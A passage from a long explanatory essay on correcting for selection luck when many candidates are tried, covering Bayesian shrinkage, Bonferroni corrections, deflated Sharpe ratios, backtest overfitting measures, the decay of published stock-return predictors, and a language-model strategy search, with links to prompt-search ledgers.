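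Gelman and his co-authors use the example of eight schools that coached pupils for a college admission test. The school with the best result had an estimated gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. Their multilevel model reduced the estimate to 11. They then simulated eight such schools a thousand times, with true gains that differed only modestly. Ordinary significance tests found at least one significant difference between two schools in 47% of the simulations, and 37% of the differences they found significant favored the wrong school. The multilevel model found a significant difference in only 5% of the simulations, with no explicit penalty for the number of comparisons.

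Gelman and colleagues also doubt that researchers should worry so much about effects of exactly zero, which they consider rare in social science. They think getting the sign or size of an effect wrong is a more serious error. Their view fits prompts quite well, since rewriting an instruction will seldom leave the success rate exactly the same.

Gelman and colleagues accept that a penalty can make sense. One published study claimed that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They counted 20 comparisons the researcher could have made with the same data, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025. Real differences in sex ratios are tiny, so "no effect" is close to the truth, and they say a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" in this case. They would still prefer a larger study or a sensible prior.

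The Bonferroni correction and the Bayesian calculation can lead to opposite decisions about the same ledger. In the search with 100 prompts, the best score was 65 and seven others were between 60 and 64. Multiplying the winner's p-value by 100 gives 0.18, so the prompt is rejected under the Bonferroni correction, but the Bayesian calculation gives it an 80% chance of being good. If the assumptions about strong and weak proposers are right, using the correction means discarding a prompt that is probably good.

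Mayo worries about that "if". Suppose a search turns up a result 2.5 standard errors above zero. The data are then about 20 times as likely under the best-fitting alternative as under no effect, and someone who started with even odds between the two ends up 95% sure of the alternative. If luck easily produces such results in a long search, it just as easily produces this misplaced confidence. Mayo grants that Bayesians can avoid the problem with a suitable prior or shrinkage, but she thinks protection against selection shouldn't be optional. Dawid partly agrees. In a comment on Senn's 2013 post, he warned that selection can greatly increase the influence of the prior, and that a conventional prior may then give conclusions "you simply should not believe."

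For a self-improving loop, the multilevel model seems the better choice when the ledger holds many comparable candidates, because the developer can check the assumed spread against their scores. With only a handful of candidates, the result depends mostly on the model's assumptions, so a crude penalty is safer.

### Which trials belong together?

Any correction needs a *family*, the set of trials that the developer counts together. Critics of adjustment are most persuasive on this point, because it is unclear whether a team should count the prompts from this round, from the whole project, or from everything it has ever tried.

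Mayo's reasoning suggests that the family contains every candidate the team could have announced in the winner's place, because the probability that matters to her is the chance that the search would turn up at least one impressive result. Failures from an unrelated project don't count. But a reader who picks the most striking of fifty teams' announcements has made a further selection, and should count all fifty teams' trials.

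Gelman and colleagues' method requires the candidates to be *exchangeable*, which means that nobody has reason beforehand to expect one to be better than another. They wouldn't put five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups into a single set of 120 interchangeable effects. They add that classical corrections have the same problem, because those also treat all comparisons alike.

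These two criteria can give different sets of trials. A loop might try 900 prompt edits and 100 changes to its tool code, then announce the best one, a code change. All 1,000 trials affect how likely the loop was to announce something worthless, but the other 99 code changes are a much better guide than the prompt edits to how good this one is. Some of the disagreement over families therefore comes from asking different questions, and a reader can answer both if the ledger records each candidate's type.

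### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about whether data support a theory more strongly when the theory predicted them. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says a hypothesis *accommodates* data if its author designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but it seemingly played no part in how he built general relativity, so the theory counts as having predicted it.

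By this definition, the claim that a prompt is the best of a thousand only accommodates the scores on the selection set, because the team based the claim on those scores. A good score on a fresh test set is a successful prediction, even if the questions were written before the prompt.

The more common view among philosophers now is that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue, and few think it is better in itself. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, likewise holds that the severity of the test is what matters when someone uses the same data twice. On either account, a selection-set score can be respectable evidence once someone has corrected it for the search,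 and that correction requires the ledger of attempted changes.

Dellsén adds, in favour of accommodation, that nobody can have doctored data to suit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. A selection set fixed before the search began has this advantage over a "fresh" test that the team chose after it knew which candidate had won.

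## How is a backtest corrected for the number of strategies tried?

Financial economists worked out how to correct a strategy's score on old data for the other strategies tried, because new data arrive slowly in trading. A researcher who has used up the price history has to wait a year for another year of prices, whereas a developer who runs out of fresh arithmetic problems can write more. Some of the correction methods need only the number of failed strategies, while others need the daily returns of every one.

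### Why trading met the problem early

Everyone in a market searches the same short price history. For many kinds of asset, it covers at most a couple of decades of daily data, according to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019; PnL means profit and loss). The signals are also weak. The same paper describes Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 as commonplace among commodity trading advisors, a class of funds that mostly follow price trends. Over ten years, luck alone gives a worthless strategy's measured ratio a standard deviation of about 0.32, nearly as large as the true ratios one hopes to find. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.4 needs 25 years of data before its measured ratio is, on average, two standard errors above zero.

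Backtests cost almost nothing to run. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the example of a popular rule for owning a share whenever its average price over the last few days is above its average over a longer period. Every choice of the two periods is another trial, and so is every choice about when to take profits or cut losses. Each on/off setting doubles the number of versions, so seven settings give 128. If these versions were independent and all worthless, the best would average a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 on one year of data.

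Bailey and colleagues argue that the usual statistical defences against overfitting did not help much, because they penalise the complexity of a single model and do not account for the other models the researcher tried.

### Minimum backtest length

Bailey and colleagues calculated how much data a search needs so that luck alone would not be expected to produce a good-looking result. Their derivation uses K(N), the expected largest of N standard normal draws, and assumes that the strategies are independent and have no true expected return above the risk-free rate.

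1. Take T daily returns with standard deviation s. Their average has a standard deviation of s/√T. Dividing by s, the measured daily Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√T.
2. To annualise the ratio, multiply it by √q, where q is the number of trading days in a year. Over y years T equals qy, so the annual ratio has a standard deviation of 1/√y. The q has cancelled, which means that recording returns more often does not make a worthless strategy easier to expose.
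3. The best of N strategies therefore has an average annual Sharpe ratio of K(N)/√y.
4. Setting this equal to a target ratio S and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

y = (K(N) / S)²

For 45 strategies, K(N) is about 2.24, and its square is 5.0. Someone who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data should therefore expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.

| Strategies tried | Years at which the best worthless one averages a ratio of 1 | Years for a ratio of 0.5 |
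|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| 45 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 42 |

The last column matters most for realistic strategies. Many assets have only about twenty years of data, and a researcher who hopes to find a ratio of 0.5 in that data reaches the limit after 45 tries.

Under the assumptions of Bailey and colleagues, trying 45 worthless strategies on five years of data gives about a 44% chance that at least one reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1, and trying 100 gives a 72% chance. Their claim that anyone who goes beyond 45 tries is "almost guaranteed" to find such a strategy is therefore too strong. The danger is still real well before 45 tries, because a single worthless strategy named in advance would reach 1 only 1.3% of the time. Bailey and colleagues warn that a backtest longer than their minimum can still be overfit.

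To illustrate the problem, they generated 1,000 days of fake prices, about four years, from a random walk. They then searched the prices for a monthly trading rule by varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations entered on the 11th business day of the month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a test designed for a single strategy put the probability that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. If the 8,800 strategies had been independent, the best would have averaged about 1.9 over four years. The best of about a hundred independent strategies would be expected to reach 1.27. That number is plausible because most of the combinations hold nearly the same positions as their neighbours.

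The only input this calculation requires is the number of independent trials. If a researcher tries 1,000 strategies but reports only 45, five years of data will look sufficient when almost eleven years were needed. The best of 1,000 worthless strategies will have, on average, a ratio of 1.46 over five years, so a reader who expects a ratio of 1 from luck alone will attribute the rest to skill.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

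Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the same idea into a test for one particular backtest. It compares the winner with the ratio that luck would be expected to produce, and also allows for the length of the record and the shape of the returns:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) SR²) )

SR₀ = √V × K(N)

- SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio per period. With daily returns this is the daily ratio, so an annual figure has to be divided by the square root of the number of trading days.
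- N is the number of independent trials, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Together they set the bar SR₀, which is the average ratio of the best candidate if every strategy is worthless and the whole spread between them is luck.
- T is the number of returns. A longer record makes the same lead over the bar more convincing.
- γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the extreme results are mostly losses.
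- γ₄ is the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme results are. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and researchers usually require at least 0.95.

The formula includes skewness and kurtosis because some strategies earn small, steady profits until they suffer a large loss. A short record may contain few of those losses, so its Sharpe ratio is less certain than it looks. In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. Tested against a Sharpe ratio of zero, with no correction for trials, the fund would score 0.982 if its returns followed a bell curve. Its actual returns had a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, which lowered the score to 0.913. A third year with the same statistics would have raised it to 0.953.

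Suppose a team tries 100 strategies on five years of data, or 1,250 daily returns. Their annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0, and its returns have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 8.

1. Dividing by √250 gives a daily ratio of 0.1265 for the winner and a daily spread of 0.0316.
2. K(100) is 2.53, so the bar is 0.0316 × 2.53 = 0.080 a day, or 1.27 a year.
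3. The numerator is (0.1265 − 0.080) × √1,249, or 1.64.
4. The denominator is √(1 + 0.1265 + 0.028), or 1.07.
5. The quotient is 1.53, and Φ(1.53) is 0.937.

The strategy fails. With the same returns and the same spread, it would have passed if the team had made only 50 attempts:

| Trials | Bar, as an annual Sharpe ratio | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.994 |
| 50 | 1.14 | 0.964 |
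| 100 | 1.27 | 0.937 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.78 |

The test needs the failed strategies' Sharpe ratios as well as their number, so leaving failures out can distort both N and V. Suppose the team deletes the worst 80 of its 100 trials. If it still used the correct spread, the deflated ratio would rise from 0.937 to 0.986. But the 20 best strategies have similar Sharpe ratios. If all 100 ratios followed a bell curve, the spread among those 20 would be only about 0.23, which would lower the bar from 1.27 to 0.44 and raise the deflated ratio to 0.999. An honest team would make the same mistake if it kept notes only on its promising ideas.

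Some trials have no Sharpe ratio. In the project that *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) describes, most of the 545 trials measured forecasting accuracy or similar quantities, so the paper replaced V with the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio estimate. With so many trials and only 139 test days, the bar came to a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, which almost no strategy could pass and which was far above anything the project's portfolios achieved.

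N should count independent trials, but strategies in one search are often closely related. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine clusters and used N = 9, while *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates an effective number from the correlations between parameter settings. The South African strategy had a deflated ratio of 0.40 with N = 9, but it would have been below 0.02 with N = 2,304 and the same spread.

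The correction also makes sense only for strategies that were part of the search. Gencay included a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index as a benchmark. It scored 0.98 without the correction and 0.31 when corrected for an agent's 102 trials. Gencay notes that the lower score is too harsh, because the index fund was not found through a search.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A researcher who has kept every strategy's returns can check directly whether picking the best one works. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, introduced a way to measure this, called *combinatorially symmetric cross-validation*. The researcher picks the best strategy on half of the data, checks where it ranks on the other half, and repeats this for every possible way of halving the data.

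Four strategies and four periods are enough to show how it works. The table gives percentage returns.

| Strategy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 | −5 | −2 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| C | −4 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

Strategy A has the best total, so a team that reports only its winner would report A. The procedure then runs as follows:

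1. Divide the history into an even number of equal blocks. Here there are four.
2. Choose half of the blocks as the selection set. Four blocks allow six choices.
3. Find the strategy that did best on those blocks. This example uses total return, but researchers normally use the Sharpe ratio.
4. Rank that strategy among all the strategies on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat for every choice, and count how often the winner ends up at or below the median.

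| Periods used to choose | Winner | Winner's return in the other periods | Winner's rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | −7 | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | A | 3 | 2nd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 0 | 3rd |
| 2 and 3 | C | −1 | 3rd |
| 2 and 4 | B | 4 | 2nd |
| 3 and 4 | C | −5 | 4th |

The winner finishes in the bottom half in four of the six splits, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, is 0.67. Picking at random would give about 0.5, so in this history picking the best past performer was slightly worse than picking at random. Real applications use more blocks, such as Gencay's 16, which allow 12,870 splits. Bailey and colleagues proposed rejecting a strategy if PBO is above 0.05, according to the course text *Backtesting and Validation*.

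PBO depends only on the winner's rank, so it can be low even when the winner makes no money. Subtracting 12 from every number in the table of returns would make every strategy lose money in every period, but the ranks would not change and PBO would still be 0.67. A strategy that always lost 1% while its rivals always lost 5% would have a PBO of zero. In one of Gencay's searches, PBO was 0.01, yet the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on fresh data. The winner had kept its high rank among candidates that mostly lost money.

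The same splits can supply the missing information. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) lists several other measures that come with the procedure, including the probability that the chosen strategy loses money on the other half. In the example, this probability is three in six before the subtraction and six in six after it.

Koshiyama and Firoozye also make two criticisms. First, cutting up the history and joining distant blocks breaks some of the dependence between one day and the next. Second, the splits reuse the same blocks many times, so six splits (or 12,870) provide much less evidence than that many separate tests. In the example, choosing on periods 1 and 2 and testing on 3 and 4 uses the same numbers as doing the reverse.

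PBO requires a fuller ledger than the deflated Sharpe ratio does, because it needs every strategy's returns over the same dates. Missing strategies can make the reported PBO too low or too high. In the example, if A and C are left out, B beats D in every split and PBO drops to zero. If only D is left out, the winner never finishes above the median of the remaining three, so PBO rises to 1. Omitting weak strategies can raise PBO because the winner is then ranked against stronger ones. Omitting strategies that did well only briefly can lower it by removing the evidence that the search tends to pick them. A reader who knows that the record is incomplete therefore can't assume that the true PBO is higher than the reported one.

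### Resampling the whole set of strategies

The econometrician Halbert White had published a way to test the best of many strategies more than a decade earlier. His Reality Check (2000) uses a bootstrap, like the leaderboard correction described earlier, but it estimates how large a lead luck could give to the best strategy if none of them could really beat a benchmark. In the version that Koshiyama and Firoozye describe, it has four steps:

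1. Compute each strategy's average return above the benchmark, and note the largest. This is the winner's lead.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats. On each day drawn, take the returns of all the strategies together. This preserves the correlations between them.
3. For each strategy, subtract its real average from its average in the artificial history, and note the largest difference. The subtraction removes any advantage that a strategy had in the real data, so what remains is luck.
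4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of artificial histories in which the largest difference exceeds the winner's lead.

If the best of 200 strategies beat the benchmark by 4% a year, and luck gave at least one of them a larger lead in 1,800 of 10,000 artificial histories, the p-value is 0.18. The researcher doesn't have to estimate how many of the 200 strategies are independent, because near-copies rise and fall together in every artificial history and so add little to the largest lead.

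The subtraction treats a strategy that loses 10% a year as though it matched the benchmark. If that strategy's returns are volatile, it can often produce the largest difference, so a few dozen bad strategies can keep the test from detecting a good one. Peter Reinhard Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) addresses this by leaving clearly bad strategies with their bad averages, so they seldom influence the result. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) summarises the change as re-centring the distribution that represents luck, which improves the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a strategy that really is better.

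Both tests check only whether the best strategy beats the benchmark. Romano and Wolf extended White's method to find other strategies that beat it. Their procedure sets aside every strategy that passes, recalculates the threshold from those that remain, and repeats until no more pass.

Like PBO, these tests need the full return history of every strategy tried. But with the Reality Check, we know that an incomplete record makes the p-value too small. Removing a losing strategy can only lower the largest difference in an artificial history or leave it the same. If the researcher submits only the winner, the calculation becomes an ordinary test of one strategy.

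### Haircuts and higher hurdles

Investors have long discounted the Sharpe ratios that people show them, often by half. Harvey (2013), an early version of a paper that Campbell Harvey wrote with Yan Liu, proposes a way to calculate the right discount, or *haircut*, for each case. The method starts by turning the Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio, which is the number of standard errors by which the average return exceeds zero. For an annual Sharpe ratio this is

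t = SR × √(years of data)

The usual threshold is a t-ratio of 2.0, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. In the published version, *Backtesting*, the threshold generally rises with the number of tests.

Koshiyama and Firoozye describe the simplest form of the haircut, which assumes independent trials. The researcher substitutes the winning strategy's p-value for α in the earlier formula 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ, which gives a larger, adjusted p-value. The researcher then finds the Sharpe ratio that would have this adjusted p-value in a single test, and reports it in place of the original ratio.

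A Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years has a t-ratio of 2.24 and a p-value of 0.025. Adjusting for 45 attempts raises the p-value to 0.69, which corresponds to a t-ratio of 0.41 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.18. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, all with five years of data.

| Strategies tried | A ratio of 1.0 becomes | A ratio of 2.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.77 |
| 45 | 0.18 | 1.60 |
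| 100 | 0.04 | 1.50 |

Halving every Sharpe ratio therefore cuts too little from weak strategies found in long searches and too much from strong ones. The same reasoning gives the minimum return a strategy needs. If only one strategy is tested and its annual returns have a standard deviation of 10%, it must average about 8.8% a year above the safe rate over five years to be statistically significant. If it is one of 45 attempts, a Bonferroni correction raises that minimum to 14.6%.

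For correlated trials, Harvey and Liu use other corrections. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false discovery. The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method, which Harvey and Liu prefer for finance, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass. Using the simple formula or Bonferroni requires the winner's p-value and the number of attempts, while using Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli requires the p-values of all the attempts. In the simple formula, an understated count always makes the haircut too small. A researcher who tried 100 strategies but reports only ten attempts would get a corrected ratio of 0.54 instead of 0.04.

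The haircut and the deflated Sharpe ratio can lead to opposite conclusions about the same strategy. The earlier strategy with a ratio of 2.0 after 100 trials failed the deflated test, but its adjusted p-value under the simple haircut is about 0.0008, or 0.003 with an allowance for skewness and kurtosis. Either would normally count as strong evidence. The deflated test is stricter because the winner must beat the score that the best of 100 worthless strategies would reach on average, and must do so by about 1.6 standard errors. If all 100 strategies are independent and worthless, the best one passes in only about 0.15% of searches, rather than 5%. A deflated ratio just below 0.95 is therefore weak grounds for calling a strategy worthless, and a developer who insists on 0.95 will discard some good ones.

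Neither method estimates the winner's true Sharpe ratio. The deflated ratio is a kind of confidence level, not the probability that the strategy is good, and the haircut ratio is a p-value converted back into a Sharpe ratio. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) addresses how to estimate the true value, and the shrinkage rule gives one answer if true ratios follow a bell curve around zero. In the example, the trials' ratios have a variance of 0.25, of which five years of noise explains 0.20. Only a fifth of the winner's 2.0, or 0.4, should then be real, compared with 1.5 after the haircut. The bell curve is doubtful here because it would very rarely produce a score four standard deviations above the average, but the gap between the two figures is still a good reason not to treat a haircut ratio as a forecast.

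Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) applied the argument to a whole field. Financial economists have published hundreds of *factors*, characteristics of companies that supposedly explain why some shares earn more than others, and almost all the studies use the same few decades of American share prices. Harvey, Liu and Zhu concluded that a t-ratio of 2.0 is too lenient for a new factor, and their paper is usually quoted for a threshold of 3.0. With 20 years of data, that raises the required Sharpe ratio from 0.45 to 0.67. Even a threshold of 3.0 would satisfy a Bonferroni correction for only about 18 tests, so it suits a field with hundreds of factors only if researchers accept that some published factors will be false.

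Nobody has a record of every test run across a whole field, so any correction has to guess how many factors researchers tried and dropped. If the guess is too low, the hurdle for statistical significance will be too low as well. Koshiyama and Firoozye doubt that the count can ever be complete. They ask whether analysts should correct for each other's tests, and whether anyone can analyze the data without already knowing some financial history. A researcher who backtests a single strategy of buying recent winners would record only one test, but probably chose that strategy because earlier researchers had already found that it worked on the same prices.

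## Do strategies found by search hold up on new data?

Trading strategies usually do much worse on new data than in the backtests used to select them. Selection luck would produce such a decline, but other causes could too. Markets change, and a profitable strategy attracts competitors whose trades reduce the profit. Most of the evidence comes from strategies that people designed, and researchers have used it to estimate how much of the decline is due to luck.

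### Backtests and what followed

Quantopian was a website where people wrote trading algorithms and backtested them on the company's computers, so the company knew how many backtests each user had run. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Over only six months, luck alone gives a measured annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. But this noise can't fully explain the weak relationship, because a machine-learning model that used many other features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms not used to train it.

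Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more often an author had backtested an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. Picking the luckiest of many backtests would produce this pattern, but authors may also have run more backtests on ideas that were already weak.

Rule-based strategies that investment banks sold to clients show a similar decline. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their results after launch. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio was 73%. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The percentage fall was over 30 points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. A complex strategy has more settings to adjust, so its designer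 has more chances to pick a version that did well in the backtest by luck.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain a fall that large. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the backtests covered 10.7 years on average, which gives each measured ratio a standard error of about 0.31. For luck alone to overstate the true ratio by 0.89, a typical strategy would have to be the best of roughly 300 independent and equally good versions. An automated search could easily try that many, but related versions are rarely independent.

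Some of the strategies had value. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* summarizes a follow-up in which Suhonen and Lennkh examined 349 strategies from 17 banks. Between 2008 and 2017 these earned 0.80% a year above the safe rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. These figures imply volatility below 1% a year, so they must describe a broad mixture of strategies whose ups and downs largely cancelled. Such a mixture can perform respectably even if many of its strategies are weak.

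Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 1,726 strategies from ten financial institutions. Liu rescaled every strategy to the same volatility and compared the twelve months before launch with the twelve months after. The average return fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, equivalent to a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. Each extra percentage point of return before launch was associated with only about 0.14 of a point of extra return afterwards. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data, and the paper is a preprint.

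Nobody outside the banks knows how many strategies they tested and dropped before launch, so these studies can measure the decline but can't calculate how much of it to expect from the unreported trials.

### Luck, competition and timing

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used publication dates to separate luck from competition. They followed 97 characteristics that academic papers had linked to the later returns of shares, and divided each one's history into three periods:

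1. The original period supplied the data in which researchers found the link. Returns here include any selection luck.
2. The next period runs from the end of those data to the paper's publication. The prices are new, but few traders know about the finding yet.
3. After publication, anyone can trade on it.

Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A predictor that originally earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% in the second period, before publication, and 0.42% in the third, after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, since some traders may have heard about a finding before it was published. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published papers.

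Competition also fits the finding that returns were higher for predictors that rely on volatile and thinly traded shares, where exploiting the pattern is risky or expensive. Predictors with the highest original returns lost the most after publication, but this doesn't help separate luck from competition, because an unusually high return is likely to contain more luck and also attracts more traders.

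It remains uncertain how much of the decline after publication comes from luck in the original backtest and how much from competition among traders. Liu cites evidence that overfitting accounts for most of it. Signals that take more steps to calculate tend to lose more of their Sharpe ratio, as do signals whose backtests depend on a few extreme observations, and overfitting would explain both patterns. However, the date of publication predicts the loss better than either feature. Newer signals lose more, perhaps because researchers searched harder to find them, or because traders now copy research faster.

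Timing is a third cause. Among the one-fifth of Liu's strategies launched when their type had been performing worst, returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the year after launch. Among the two-fifths launched after their type's strongest runs, returns fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points. Liu found no sign that banks launched strategies at their individual peaks, so the problem seems to be that banks launch whole types of strategy after recent conditions have boosted their returns. When Liu compared each strategy with others of the same type, the average decline was 1.3 points instead of 3.1, although Liu did not rescale the smaller figure for volatility.

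The formal test of this timing effect is less convincing than the simple comparison of launch conditions. Liu defines decay so that negative numbers mean deterioration, but then interprets a positive coefficient as more deterioration. The simple comparison avoids this problem, though some of its pattern would appear in any returns that drift back towards their average.

### Are most published predictors real?

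A predictor that loses half its return may still be real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu concluded in 2016 that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false, given how many tests researchers have run. Two later lines of research reached the opposite conclusion about published predictors.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, rebuilt 153 published factors, tested them in 93 countries and found that most held up. They used a multilevel model of the kind Gelman and colleagues recommend, with a prior expectation that each factor earns nothing. The model estimates each factor partly from the results of others built on a similar idea, such as buying cheap shares. If many versions of an idea work, each becomes more credible, so a large number of known factors can strengthen the evidence.

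Jensen and colleagues' best safeguard against bias from unreported trials is the foreign data. A researcher who picked a factor because it happened to fit American prices did not pick it for its results in Japan. However, the 93 countries are not 93 independent tests, because a factor often does well or badly in many markets at once.

Andrew Chen infers the number of unreported trials from the results that journals did publish. Suppose journals have published 100 predictors with t-ratios above 2, including 50 above 3. If every predictor were worthless, about 4.6% of trials would produce a t-ratio above 2 in absolute value, and 0.27% would produce one above 3. Researchers would therefore need about 18,500 trials to get 50 results above 3. Those trials would produce over 840 results above 2, so more than 700 results that passed the usual threshold would have to be missing from the journals.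 It is more plausible that many of the 100 predictors are real.

The argument is stronger for larger t-ratios. In *The Limits of p-Hacking* (2021), Chen points out that dozens of published t-ratios are above 6. Luck produces a result that extreme about once in 500 million trials. If 10,000 researchers each tried eight worthless factors every day, they would find one such result roughly every 17 years and would need centuries to find dozens.

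In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Chen and Zimmermann (2020) used the same reasoning to estimate the average overstatement. They fitted a model in which predictors differ in their true returns and mostly the significant ones reach journals. By their estimate, selection accounts for only 12% of the average published return. This is consistent with McLean and Pontiff's upper limit of 26%, and would mean that most of the later decline has other causes.

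Chen also uses studies in which researchers had computers test thousands of accounting ratios and recorded every result, including the failures. If 20% of those ratios have a t-ratio beyond 2, and about 5% would by luck alone, then at most a quarter of the significant results are false. Applying that limit to results published in journals assumes that academics' ideas are at least as good as the computer's.

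Harvey and his co-authors give more weight to the tests that nobody reported. Harvey and Yan Liu argue that the discount on a backtest has to cover data mining by earlier researchers as well as by the person presenting it. Someone who takes this view can answer that it is hard to tell from published results how many failures lie below the threshold, because those results may look much the same whether researchers abandoned a thousand worthless ideas or ten thousand. Chen accepts part of this point. He argues in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to Be Raised?* that the right threshold is hard to determine because it depends on those unseen failures, but he thinks the share of published findings that are real is easier to estimate.

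The two sides are partly answering different questions. A threshold of 3 is meant to keep false discoveries rare, so it will reject many real predictors with a t-ratio of 2.5. Chen's evidence persuades me that missing such a threshold is a poor reason to think a published factor is false.

 

### A language model's hundred strategies

Asset pricing lacks a complete record of trials, but an automated search can keep one. In Gencay's main experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 composed 100 strategies from a fixed menu of indicators, with a rotating list of twenty trading ideas as hints, and 99 of the strategies were valid. Selection used data from 2017 to 2021, and the fresh data covered 2022 to 2025. The strategies traded the 200 most heavily traded shares among 453 large American companies, and the simulation included realistic trading costs. The full record contained 102 trials.

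The best strategy traded against recent price moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio on the selection set was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding the shares. That was above the 1.21 expected from the best of 102 worthless trials, but the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On the fresh data, which covered four years, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for buy-and-hold. The strategy earned 4.7% over that period, while buy-and-hold earned 40.8%.

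The 95% interval for the strategy's new ratio ran from −0.80 to 1.14. The ratio clearly declined, since the backtest's 1.69 is above that range. But the interval includes buy-and-hold's 0.60, so four years of data aren't enough to establish that the strategy was truly worse than buy-and-hold.

The deflated ratio also depends heavily on how one counts trials. Gencay counted near-duplicate strategies as separate trials. If the 102 trials had been equivalent to only eight independent ones, with the same spread, the threshold would have been about 0.70 and the deflated ratio about 0.99. The strategy would then have passed the test, even though it did badly on the new data.

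Gencay repeated the search in several ways:

| Search | Sharpe ratio on the selection set | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 100 candidates | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 100 candidates | 0.44 | 0.18 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, five runs with 18 trials each | not reported | 0.15 to 0.29 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1, 39 exchange-traded funds | 0.37 | not reported | −0.23 |

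Claude Sonnet 5 tried 39 different combinations of indicators, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1, but its best strategy lost 29% on the fresh data. The search over exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like shares) used longer periods, with 2007 to 2016 for selection and 2017 to 2025 as fresh data. The estimated probability of backtest overfitting in that search was 0.80, which correctly indicated overfitting before anyone looked at the fresh data.

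The five shorter runs are the hardest to interpret. All five winners gained between 26% and 33% on the fresh data, but none came close to passing the deflated test. Three of the five were almost the same strategy, so the five results are much weaker evidence than five separate discoveries would be. The winners' Sharpe ratios were also close to that of buy-and-hold in the same years. The strategies may have a real advantage, but these results can't confirm it.

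The study is a preprint by Gencay, an independent researcher working alone, who has published the evaluation code and the complete search records so that others can check the calculations. The list of companies contains mostly firms that still exist, which makes strategies that own shares look better than they were. The general result has some outside support. Gencay cites Li and colleagues (2025), who retested published trading strategies based on language models over two decades and more than a hundred securities, and found that the reported advantages shrank substantially.

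### Why a good strategy can fail the test

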